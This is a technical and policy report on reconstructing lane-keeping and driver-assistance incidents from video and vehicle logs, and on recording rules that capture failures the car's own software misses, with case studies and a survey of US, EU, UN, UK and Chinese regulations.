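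The timeline that NHTSA requested from Tesla is a good template for reconstructing the sunset drift, although NHTSA would not require one for it because there was no crash. The timeline starts 30 seconds before the first violation and ends with the last violation, the driver switching the system off or a crash, whichever comes latest. It covers the accuracy of the system's perception, any conflict with map data, the path the system planned, what it displayed to the driver, its alerts, its reading of the driver's attention and hands, and the driver's own steering, braking and accelerating.

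A shortened version could look like this, where time zero is the moment the car reaches the line. Both offsets are to the left of the lane's centre.

| Time | True offset | Offset in the car's record | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 s | 0 | 0 | System on, no alerts |
| −2 s | 0 | 0 | Sun almost straight ahead |
| −1 s | 0.41 m | 0.05 m | Lane status "detected" |
| 0 | 0.85 m | 0.1 m | No alert |
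| +0.8 s | 1.2 m | 0.1 m | Driver steers right |
| +1.2 s | 0.85 m | None | Driver's steering has switched the system off |

At worst, the software placed the lane 1.1 m too far left. The true offset has to come from the video and the survey, not from the car's display or the software's computed offset. Running another lane detector on the same video could help, but the same glare may affect it too.

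A full timeline would also have a column for conflicts with the map, although a car with ordinary GPS could not have detected a 1.1 m error that way.

Some incidents lack the data for such a timeline. Under an extension NHTSA granted in March 2026, Tesla was to supply agreed data where they existed and a detailed narrative for the other incidents. A reader cannot recompute an offset from a narrative, even an accurate one.

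The Philadelphia crash shows how to read perception data. The Ford, in hands-free mode, hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, its record contains the values "no vehicle" and "moving". The module writes "moving" by default when it has detected nothing. An image from one second before impact shows a car in the lane about 100 feet ahead. Two seconds before impact, the record does contain a vehicle at 71 m, but it was moving and about 15 feet to the right. A reader who overlooked the sideways distance could conclude that the Ford had detected the Elantra in time.

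The record also contained normal values for factors that can impair the forward camera, such as blockage, as one would expect in a perception failure.

### Check the driver's inputs and the alerts

On the sunset bend, the steering record shows no force from the driver until 0.8 seconds after the car reached the line, so the system probably steered the car over it. The driver may still have had a hand on the wheel, because a light touch may produce no measurable force.

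NHTSA also asks whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Such a driver might notice the drift 0.7 seconds after it starts, when the car is 0.3 m off centre. If they took 1.5 seconds to react, they would begin correcting 2.2 seconds into the drift, when the car was already 0.1 m over the line. They could probably have kept the crossing small but not prevented it.

An alert in the record may not have reached the driver. In Philadelphia, the Ford requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash, but the NTSB could not tell whether the car gave it, because the module does not record that. The car also rated its driver as attentive, with high confidence, for the five seconds before the crash. The image from the driver-facing camera shows her holding a dark object in front of her, and the NTSB concluded that she had probably been using a phone. Perception software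 produces the attention rating, just as it produces the lane position, so both need to be checked against images.

### State the uncertainty

Each step adds some error to the measured overlap. These are plausible standard deviations for the sunset case:

| Source of error | Size |
|---|---|
| Reading the image | 2 cm |
| Road survey | 2 cm |
| Direction of the camera (0.2 degrees at 10 m) | 3.5 cm |
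| Timing of the frame | 1 cm |
| Car's width and position of the camera | 1 cm |
| Combined | 4.7 cm |

If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. The 95 percent interval extends about twice that far on either side of the estimate, which puts the overlap between 0.26 and 0.44 m. The interval does not include zero, so the investigator can report that the car crossed the line. At 20 frames a second, the crossing appears in 24 frames, but measuring all of them would not shrink the interval much, because an error in the camera's direction affects every frame alike.

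The report should give a separate confidence level for each claim. The crossing itself is close to certain. There is also good evidence that the software misplaced the lane, if the record of its computed offset is complete. Glare is only a plausible cause of the error, since the sun's position fits but a worn line or a shadow could have had the same effect. Repeating the drive at the same hour with the same software version would test this explanation. If the software misplaces the lane in low sun but not under cloud, glare becomes a much more likely cause.

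### Mountain View

The 2018 crash in Mountain View shows that investigators can reconstruct a car's movements from a limited log. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reports that the Tesla's continuous log contained no satellite position. The agency knew where the car had hit the crash cushion, so it worked backwards from there using speed and time. For example, the car averaged 63.6 mph between 5.9 and 4.9 seconds before impact. At that speed it would travel about 93 feet in one second, close to the 94-foot difference between the published distances of 560 and 466 feet.

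This locates the car along the road but not across it. The published table has one reading a second for sideways movement. At 5.9 seconds, the steering wheel was 5.6 degrees to the left and the sideways acceleration was 0.122 g, or 1.2 m/s². A second later, both were close to zero. If the turn lasted half a second at that acceleration, the car would have moved about 1 m to the left within two seconds of starting to turn. If it lasted one and a half seconds, the car would have moved about 2.2 m. The table alone cannot distinguish the two, but dashcam video from an oncoming car shows that the Tesla left the lane and travelled through the gore, while the sedan it had been following stayed in the lane.

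According to the NTSB's account in *Tesla crash* (Wagman, 2020), the software tracked both lane lines until about five seconds before impact, then lost them and began to follow lines to the left. About 3.5 seconds before impact, it found a "right high-confidence lane line" and tracked the two borders of the gore. The car was by then almost centred between them, so a trigger based on its offset from the supposed lane would have recorded nothing. The times are too coarse to show whether the software lost the lines before or after the car began to steer left.

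Four days after the crash, NTSB investigators drove through the site at about the same time of day. The line on the right side of the gore, which was also the left edge of the Tesla's lane, had faded along the first half of the gore, and the line on the left side of the gore was more prominent. Tesla's engineers suggested that the software had briefly lost its lane prediction, identified a stronger line to the left, or both. The state later repainted the lines, and in July it added chevrons inside the gore, so investigators surveying the site that summer would not have seen the markings as they were at the time of the crash.

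The sun was 26.5 degrees above the horizon and about 6 degrees to the left of the car's heading. On the test drive, it caused only minor glare and the lines were visible. This is good evidence of what a person could see, but the NTSB could not determine how the light had affected the camera. It left open the exact reason for the steering, which seems right given the surviving evidence. The site may also have contributed, since vehicles had hit the same crash cushion at least five times in the previous three years.

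The most useful evidence came from the driver's own steering corrections. His family and a friend reported that he had complained of Autopilot steering towards the gore on earlier drives. The NTSB searched 15 days of logs between 9 and 10 a.m., when he usually drove to work, and found two mornings on which Autopilot steered left, apparently near the gore, and the driver steered back within two seconds. One was 19 March, the day he texted the friend that Autopilot had almost led him to hit the median again. Neither event caused a crash, and there may have been others outside the period searched. An investigator of the sunset drift could search the records of other cars on that bend for the same pattern of a leftward movement by the system and a quick correction by the driver.

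The software version also needed checking, because a test with the latest software would have tested a different system from the one that crashed. Tesla had released an update meant to improve the recognition of faded lines and had tried 13 times to send it to this car in the nine days before the crash, but every attempt failed because of a poor connection.

### Katy

A log can also disprove an account that blames the software. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) quotes the sheriff's office as saying the driver reported using an automated driving assistance system at the time. Within days, Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, said the driver had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator, and that the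 car had reached 73 mph.

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report published on 15 July, supports Tesla on the main points. Data recovered from the car showed the accelerator at 100 percent and a speed above 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The street ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right, and security camera footage showed the car going straight on. Covering Katy, a local news site, reports that prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July.

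The driver's statement was partly right. According to the NTSB, Full Self-Driving was engaged, but the driver had overridden its speed control with a pedal. A record showing only that the system was engaged would have supported the driver's account, which the pedal reading corrected. Fortune (2026) takes the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and a pedal reading cannot show whether the driver meant to press the brake.

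This log is more trustworthy than a log of lane positions because the car measures its pedal and speed directly, without having to recognise anything in a camera image. Sensors can still fail, and Tesla's statement and the NTSB's finding both come from the same car's data, so an outside check is worthwhile. The security footage could provide one. At 70 mph, a car covers 20 m in 0.64 seconds, or about 19 frames of video at 30 frames a second. At 30 mph, it would take about 45 frames, so even a poor recording could distinguish the two speeds.

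### When no video survives

Without video, the answer depends on which other records exist. Suppose that, for the sunset drift, speed, yaw rate and a survey of the road show that the car moved 1.2 m to the left relative to the bend. To work out where the car ended up, the investigator also needs to know where in the lane it started. The lane offset that the software recorded before the glare may be reliable enough if it had been steady on a clearly marked stretch.

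Suppose the starting position is uncertain by 0.3 m, the yaw-rate error adds 0.17 m over the 2.75 seconds of the drift, and an error of 0.1 degrees in the starting heading adds 0.12 m. If we treat these as independent 95 percent limits, they combine to 0.36 m, which puts the car's greatest offset between 0.84 and 1.56 m. Since the line is 0.85 m away, the car very probably crossed it, but how far it crossed is too uncertain to state as a fact.

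A rumble strip on the centre line can provide further evidence of a crossing. If its grooves are 0.3 m apart, a car travelling at 25 m/s hits about 83 of them a second. A wheel-speed or acceleration signal sampled 200 times a second could contain that vibration, but ten samples a second would be too few to show it reliably. An oncoming driver who braked or swerved may have a dashcam, and that car's records may show when the crossing happened.

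In the San Antonio investigation, the NTSB lacked the forward images but could still establish that the Ford neither braked nor steered away, and that its driver had looked ahead for at most 0.4 of the last five seconds. It could not recover what each sensor had detected, or with what confidence. For a lane crossing, an investigator in the same position might be able to show that the car left its lane but not why the software steered it there.

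If only the software's computed offset and an empty event log survive, the investigator should classify the event as undetermined. The driver's account may then be the only evidence that does not depend on the software. A second complaint about the same bend, or a test drive there in low sun, would reveal more about what happened than further study of the log.

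## Writing recording rules that do not depend on the system's own detection

The investigator measured the sunset drift from video that no event trigger had saved. Many cars would have no such video. A regulator can therefore test a recording rule by asking whether it would have made the car keep that video, or at least enough other data to show the crossing.

### Keep all the video for a limited time

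The simplest design records video from every camera throughout each drive and overwrites the oldest video when the memory is full. It has no trigger, so it keeps recording even when the system misplaces a lane. Eight cameras at 5 megabits a second each produce 40 megabits, or 5 megabytes, every second, which adds up to 150 megabytes in 30 seconds and 18 gigabytes in an hour.

| What the car keeps | 30 seconds | One hour |
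|---|---|---|
| Eight cameras, compressed | 150 MB | 18 GB |
| Front and rear cameras, compressed | 37.5 MB | 4.5 GB |
| Eight cameras, uncompressed | 8.8 GB | 1,060 GB |
| One uncompressed front image a second | 55 MB | 6.6 GB |
| 100 values for motion and lane position, 20 times a second | 0.24 MB | 29 MB |
| One visibility score per camera each second | 0.24 kB | 29 kB |

The uncompressed figures assume images of 1,280 by 960 pixels, 12 bits per pixel and 20 frames a second.

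This design would have kept the video of the crossing if someone had asked for it before the car overwrote it. One terabyte holds about 55 hours of video from eight cameras, which is nearly eight weeks of driving for an owner who drives an hour a day. A driverless taxi that drives 15 hours a day would fill it in 3.7 days. In Austin, the school district's lawyer first wrote to Waymo 71 days after the earliest violation. To cover that delay, each taxi would need about 19 TB, or 4.8 TB for the front and rear cameras alone, so the operator would probably have to copy video to its own servers.

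A rule that saved only front-camera footage could discard the best evidence. The car on the bend was driving into the sun, so its rear camera faced away from the sun. That camera would have filmed each stretch of the centre line less than a second after glare hid it from the front camera.

Compression can also erase a faint line. Saving one uncompressed front image per second would increase storage by about a third and show the crossing at least once.

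### Record how well the cameras can see

An alert log records only the events that crossed the manufacturer's chosen threshold. If the car stores the underlying score every second, an investigator can apply a different threshold later. For example, if low sun cut the camera's health score from 0.95 to 0.65 and the car gives an alert only below 0.6, the alert log would be empty, but the stored scores would show the drop.

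Scores alone would not have preserved the video of the crossing, but an investigator could have used them to identify which minute to save. They take up so little space that a car could keep them for years.

The score might not drop if the software fails to recognise glare. The car should therefore also store simpler measures, such as the camera's exposure time and the share of saturated pixels. It can also calculate the sun's position relative to its heading, as the investigator did for the bend, and this doesn't require a camera.

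The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 already requires a driverless vehicle's system to recognise conditions such as light intensity, fog, rain and lane markings, because the vehicle may drive only within its approved limits. However, the regulation's list of data to record does not include readings of these conditions.

### Let people trigger the recording

A driver who steers against the system has noticed something, even if the software did not detect it. A rule could require the car to save the 30 seconds before and after each correction, which would take 300 MB each time. This would have preserved the data from the sunset drift. In Mountain View, it would also have saved video of the driver's two earlier corrections. Most corrections will have harmless causes, such as a pothole. The rule does not help if the driver does not notice the drift or the car has no driver.

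A police notice, a regulator's request or a complaint from someone outside the car could also oblige the company to lock the video for a stated time and place. The company should do this before judging whether the allegation is plausible, since its own data may show a normal drive. Witnesses often get the time slightly wrong, so the rule should cover at least five minutes on either side of the stated time, or 3 GB in total.

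This would have kept the recording of the crossing if the driver had complained in time and the car had received the order, which it might not with a poor connection. A button that lets the driver lock recent video on board would avoid that problem.

A regulator could also ask for recordings of every pass through one bend between 5 and 7 p.m. for a week. Two hundred 30-second recordings would total 30 GB and could show whether other cars drift at the same spot.

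### Fit an independent recorder

A recorder with its own cameras, clock and power supply would keep working even if the car's systems failed or its manufacturer had chosen not to save any data. Euro NCAP's *On Road Evaluation Sensing System and Guidance* (2026), written for road evaluations by the European crash-test programme, is a possible model. It specifies front, dashboard and side cameras, preferably recording at 720p, with a horizontal view of no more than 120 degrees. A 720p image is 1,280 pixels wide, so with a 120-degree view each pixel covers about 1.6 cm on average at 10 m, compared with about 6 cm in the small images from the Ford in Philadelphia.

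An independent recorder would have captured the drift. Glare might affect its front camera too, but a side camera aimed at the road could film the line from a metre or two away. The recorder would not log where the car's software had placed the lane, so it could prove that the car crossed the line but not why. Fitting one to every car would be expensive. If a regulator fitted them to one car in 1,000, any particular crossing would have a 0.1 percent chance of happening in a car with a recorder.

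### Search old drives with hindsight

While driving, the software has a few hundredths of a second to interpret each image and cannot use later images. A program that searches stored video has neither limit, so it can work backwards from the first clear frame after the glare, run a neural network that is too slow for the car, consult a newer map, or compare the car's path with those of other cars on the same bend. On the sunset drive, such a search could find the crossing even though the car recorded an offset close to zero.

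A search can produce many more false alarms than a driver warning can and still be useful. Suppose a million minutes of driving contain 2,000 crossings, and the program flags 90 percent of them along with 1 percent of the other minutes. It would produce 11,780 clips, of which only 15 percent show a crossing. If each clip lasts 30 seconds, people could watch them all in 98 hours, compared with nearly 16,700 hours for the full million minutes.

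The search finds a crossing only if the car or the company has kept the data. A surveyed map or the paths of other cars would be a stronger check than a newer network, which may share the old one's errors.

### Send random samples to an auditor

An auditor can choose random minutes of video to review after the drives are over, so that the company cannot prepare for them. As the car records, it can send the auditor a 32-byte digital fingerprint of each minute of video. Any later change to the video would change its fingerprint, so the auditor could detect the edit. The fingerprints for an hour of driving take up less than 2 kB.

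The 30,000 minutes in the strictest audit described earlier would total 9 TB. In a fleet of a million cars, 3 percent would each upload one minute. Such a sample would almost certainly have missed the sunset drift, so this design fails the test for that event. It is still the best way to estimate how often similar drifts happen, because neither the software nor a witness influences which minutes the auditor sees.

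### Existing rules

The rules already in force, or adopted by late 2026, mostly begin with a list of events.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Vehicles | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder rule | In force, with longer recordings from 2028 | Cars with an EDR | "crash or other physical occurrence" |
| California's automated vehicle regulations | Approved in April 2026, with some parts starting later | Levels 3 to 5 | "test driver takes over"; "alleged traffic violation" |
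| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Level 3 lane keeping on divided roads | Listed events, including a "detected collision" |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force | Levels 3 to 5 | Listed events and a "triggering event" |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Fully automated vehicles | "intentional lane crossing"; "known to the manufacturer" |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law since May 2024, with the full scheme planned for 2027 | Vehicles authorised as self-driving | Depends on detailed regulations |
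| China's GB 44497-2024 | In force since January 2026 | Level 3 and above | Listed events, including collisions |

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a US recorder is triggered by a "crash or other physical occurrence" that changes the vehicle's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. CustomsMobile, which republishes the code, still had the quoted wording in June 2026.

During the sunset drift, the car went from moving left at 0.44 m/s to moving right at 0.87 m/s. Its sideways velocity changed by only 4.7 km/h, and the driver's correction took longer than 150 milliseconds, so the recorder would have saved nothing. The longer recordings will help investigators after a crash but will not make the recorder save more events.

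California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to require companies testing automated vehicles to report every disengagement, meaning every time the automated mode switched off. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new regulations on 28 April. These replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the new reporting duty applies "only to instances where a test driver takes over" in response to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably.

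Suppose the sunset drift had happened in a test vehicle and the test driver had steered back. The old rule would have required a report because the automated mode switched off. Under the new rule, someone must first decide that the misplaced lane was a malfunction or degradation, but no part was broken and the log showed normal driving. The draft text from California DMV (2025) also refers to a system's ability to drive reliably "on a sustained basis", and a company could argue that this phrase excludes a three-second drift.

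The DMV made the change because it concluded that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since they mixed routine and precautionary interventions with serious ones. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* adds that companies and others had warned of burdensome overreporting. These are good reasons not to publish a raw count of disengagements, but companies could still keep the video of each one and make it available for sampling.

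California has also added reporting triggers from outside the vehicle. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see an alleged traffic violation, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. The DMV can demand information about violations or risky behaviour. Some permits also require companies to report breaches of traffic law.

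An officer beside the bend could therefore have recorded the crossing even if the car's log was empty. But an officer is rarely present, and a notice does not guarantee that the video still exists. If the notice took two days to reach the operator of the driverless taxi with one terabyte of memory, the car would overwrite the video before the reply was due. The regulations also do not cover driver assistance systems, such as the one in the sunset example.

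**UN Regulation 157** covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. According to the copy on MarkLines, an automotive information site, it applies only to roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic, so it does not cover the two-lane bend. The nearest equivalent on a motorway would be a drift into the next lane that the driver corrects.

The recorder would then log that the system switched off because the driver steered. This gives an investigator the time of the drift but no evidence that the car crossed the lane line. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, later amendments covered "intentional" and "evasive" lane crossings and more data for the recorder. Neither term describes a crossing that happens because the system has the lane in the wrong place.

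The limits reflect the recorder's purpose. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group that developed the recorder told regulators that its main aims were to monitor overall safety and identify when the system was in control. A list of when the system was on or off is much more useful for identifying control than for monitoring safety.

**UN Regulation 185.** Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted broader rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the version for countries that approve vehicles under UN regulations as Regulation 185. Countries have six months from formal notice to object to a new UN regulation, so Regulation 185 could not have taken effect by early December.

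According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder must log events such as switching the system on or off, leaving its approved operating conditions and starting a fallback response. It must also save continuous data around triggering events such as collisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an April correction to the parallel global text makes images mandatory from seven seconds before such an event to seven seconds after it.

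Those images would be excellent evidence of the drift, but the drift itself would not trigger their recording. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, according to documents listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. If two cars drove toward each other at 25 m/s each, a 1.5-second threshold would trigger a recording when they were 75 m apart, but only if the software had detected the oncoming car and predicted a collision with it. On an empty road, the trigger would never fire. In March 2026, the working group was still clarifying what a near miss is and how recording one would improve safety, according to its notes on GlobalAutoRegs.

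The UN rules also require companies to monitor their vehicles on the road. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says that the draft required them to report "critical and significant occurrences". A company cannot judge the significance of an occurrence it does not know about. The rules do not automatically apply in the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the global text would first have to go through a national process.

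The EU's regulation for fully automated vehicles comes closest to covering an undetected lane crossing, because it requires the recorder to note the start and end of an "intentional lane crossing". But if the software has misplaced the lane, it can steer the vehicle across the real line without planning a crossing, so it records none. Even for an intentional crossing, the vehicle must store the entry only if an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision, an abandoned lane change or an EDR trigger follows within 30 seconds.

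Manufacturers must notify authorities of critical occurrences without delay and submit a yearly report on a wider range of occurrences. An occurrence is critical only if it involves a collision, and the regulation's reporting table limits the duty to occurrences "known to the manufacturer". Authorities may ask for the data behind a report, but this power does not cover drives the manufacturer never reported. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit of 1,500 vehicles a year for automated valet parking and left the recording and reporting lists unchanged.

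The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform, gives it powers to demand information from companies, and creates inspectors to investigate incidents. Those powers could support requests for data from a given time and place, if the detailed regulations make companies keep it. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, describes the challenge as defining a dataset that covers collisions, near misses and emergency manoeuvres. A vehicle drifting out of its lane on an empty road is none of these, so the scheme would also need to include lane departures.

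For cars with Regulation 157 lane keeping, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* already asks manufacturers to explain how to download the recorder's data and how long the car keeps them. The retention period determines how soon a complaint must arrive for the data to still be available.

**China.** China's recorder standard requires an entry when the system is switched on or off or asks the driver to take over, among other events, and fuller data around events such as collisions. A driver's correction could therefore mark the time of the drift, as it could under Regulation 157, but a driverless car might leave no entry. In January 2026, China's representative said the country was also preparing a wider national regulation, based on the UN text but with more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*,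 2026).

### Privacy

A car that keeps all its video also keeps pedestrians' faces, other people's number plates and a history of where its owner has been. The UN rules for ordinary event data recorders, as published on EUR-Lex, avoid much of this problem by excluding the vehicle's identification number, its location, the date and time, and information about the driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) describes a proposed amendment that keeps those exclusions.

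Investigators could not use such a recorder to answer a request for data from a particular time and place. Under the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, by contrast, each entry has a date, a time accurate to within one second and a GPS position, but anyone who downloads the entries with the EDR data gets only the time relative to the trigger.

The best compromise for video is to leave it encrypted in the car until someone makes a specific request. An auditor measuring lane position needs to see the road but not faces or number plates, so the company can blur those before sending a clip. These measures do not stop a court or the police from demanding the footage for another purpose. The law would have to limit that, and owners have good reason to object if it does not.

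### Cost and the volume of data

If storage costs 10 cents a gigabyte, one terabyte would add $100 to each car, and parts that withstand heat and vibration would cost more. Wear is a minor problem for a private car that rewrites the memory about seven times a year, but a driverless taxi would rewrite it about 100 times. Uploading everything would be much less practical, because a million cars driving an hour a day would send 18 million gigabytes daily. Most of the video should therefore stay on board.

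Industry has objected to much smaller recordings. The UN working group chose to sample EDR data ten times a second instead of twice, although manufacturers complained about the burden. Recording 50 two-byte values for 20 seconds takes 4 kB at the lower rate and 20 kB at the higher one. Most of the expense must therefore be in redesigning and testing the electronics, so a regulator should not judge the cost of a rule by storage alone. The group had also not settled whether to require fire-resistant storage, which might have saved the data in the Texas crash.

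A sensitive trigger can fill the memory with irrelevant events. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), trade bodies for car makers and suppliers argue that a sudden-deceleration trigger is too sensitive for recordings that a vehicle must keep for several months. At 5 MB a second, a 14-second recording takes 70 MB. Storing five recordings a week for six months would take about 9 GB, but storing 50 a day would take more than 600 GB. The trade bodies' objection is reasonable for a city bus or delivery lorry that brakes hard many times a day.

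That objection applies to long retention for every trigger, though, and applies less to a buffer that overwrites itself. Regulators also do not need to receive everything a car stores. A company could keep the video of every driver correction for a few weeks and send the regulator only the serious cases and a random sample of the rest.

### Trade secrets

Video of a public road reveals little about how a company's software works, but a competitor could learn from the software's lane estimates, confidence scores and thresholds. An auditor can measure a crossing from the video and the car's movements alone, and would need the software's output only to explain it.

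The EU has a workable model for the second step. Manufacturers keep confidential analysis on their own premises but must open it for inspection when they apply for approval. An auditor could examine lane estimates in the same way and publish only the number of crossings.

### Companies that look harder

A company that searches its old video will find more failures than one that does not. Under the EU's wording, it may then have more to report, because it now knows about collisions it had missed. The search may also create evidence for lawsuits, so a cautious lawyer might advise against searching at all.

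Regulators can remove much of that incentive by requiring every company to search the same share of its drives. Each report should state whether the company learned of the event from a trigger, a complaint or a later search, so that a long list of events found by searching does not look like a poor safety record. The auditor's random samples are a fairer way to compare companies than the companies' own counts.

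Lower penalties for failures that a company finds and promptly reports would also help, as long as they do not protect a company that hides failures it has found. Some bad publicity would remain, since newspapers may still report the larger number of failures.

### A rule that would have kept the crossing

A regulator could combine these designs in six requirements:

1. While driving automation is on, and for 30 seconds afterwards, the car records all its cameras, its movements and the driver's inputs, whatever its software has or has not detected.
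2. The car keeps this video for at least 50 hours of driving, and its lane estimates and visibility measures for a year. Operators of driverless fleets keep front and rear video for 75 days.
3. When the driver steers or brakes against the system, the car locks the video from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after.
4. When the company receives a police notice, a complaint or a regulator's request, it locks ten minutes of video around the stated time within 24 hours, before it assesses the allegation.
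5. An auditor selects random minutes from all drives, including those with no log entries, and the company supplies the video.
6. The company searches a fixed random share of stored drives with its latest software and an independent map, and reports what it finds.

The first requirement would have made the car on the bend record its drift, and the third would have made it lock the video as soon as the driver steered back. In a driverless car, a record of the crossing would depend on the other four requirements.

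The regulator should test the rule before relying on it. A human driver could take a car over a centre line on a closed road, with the automation running in the background and the line masked from its cameras. A week later, the regulator would give the company only the time and place and ask for the video.
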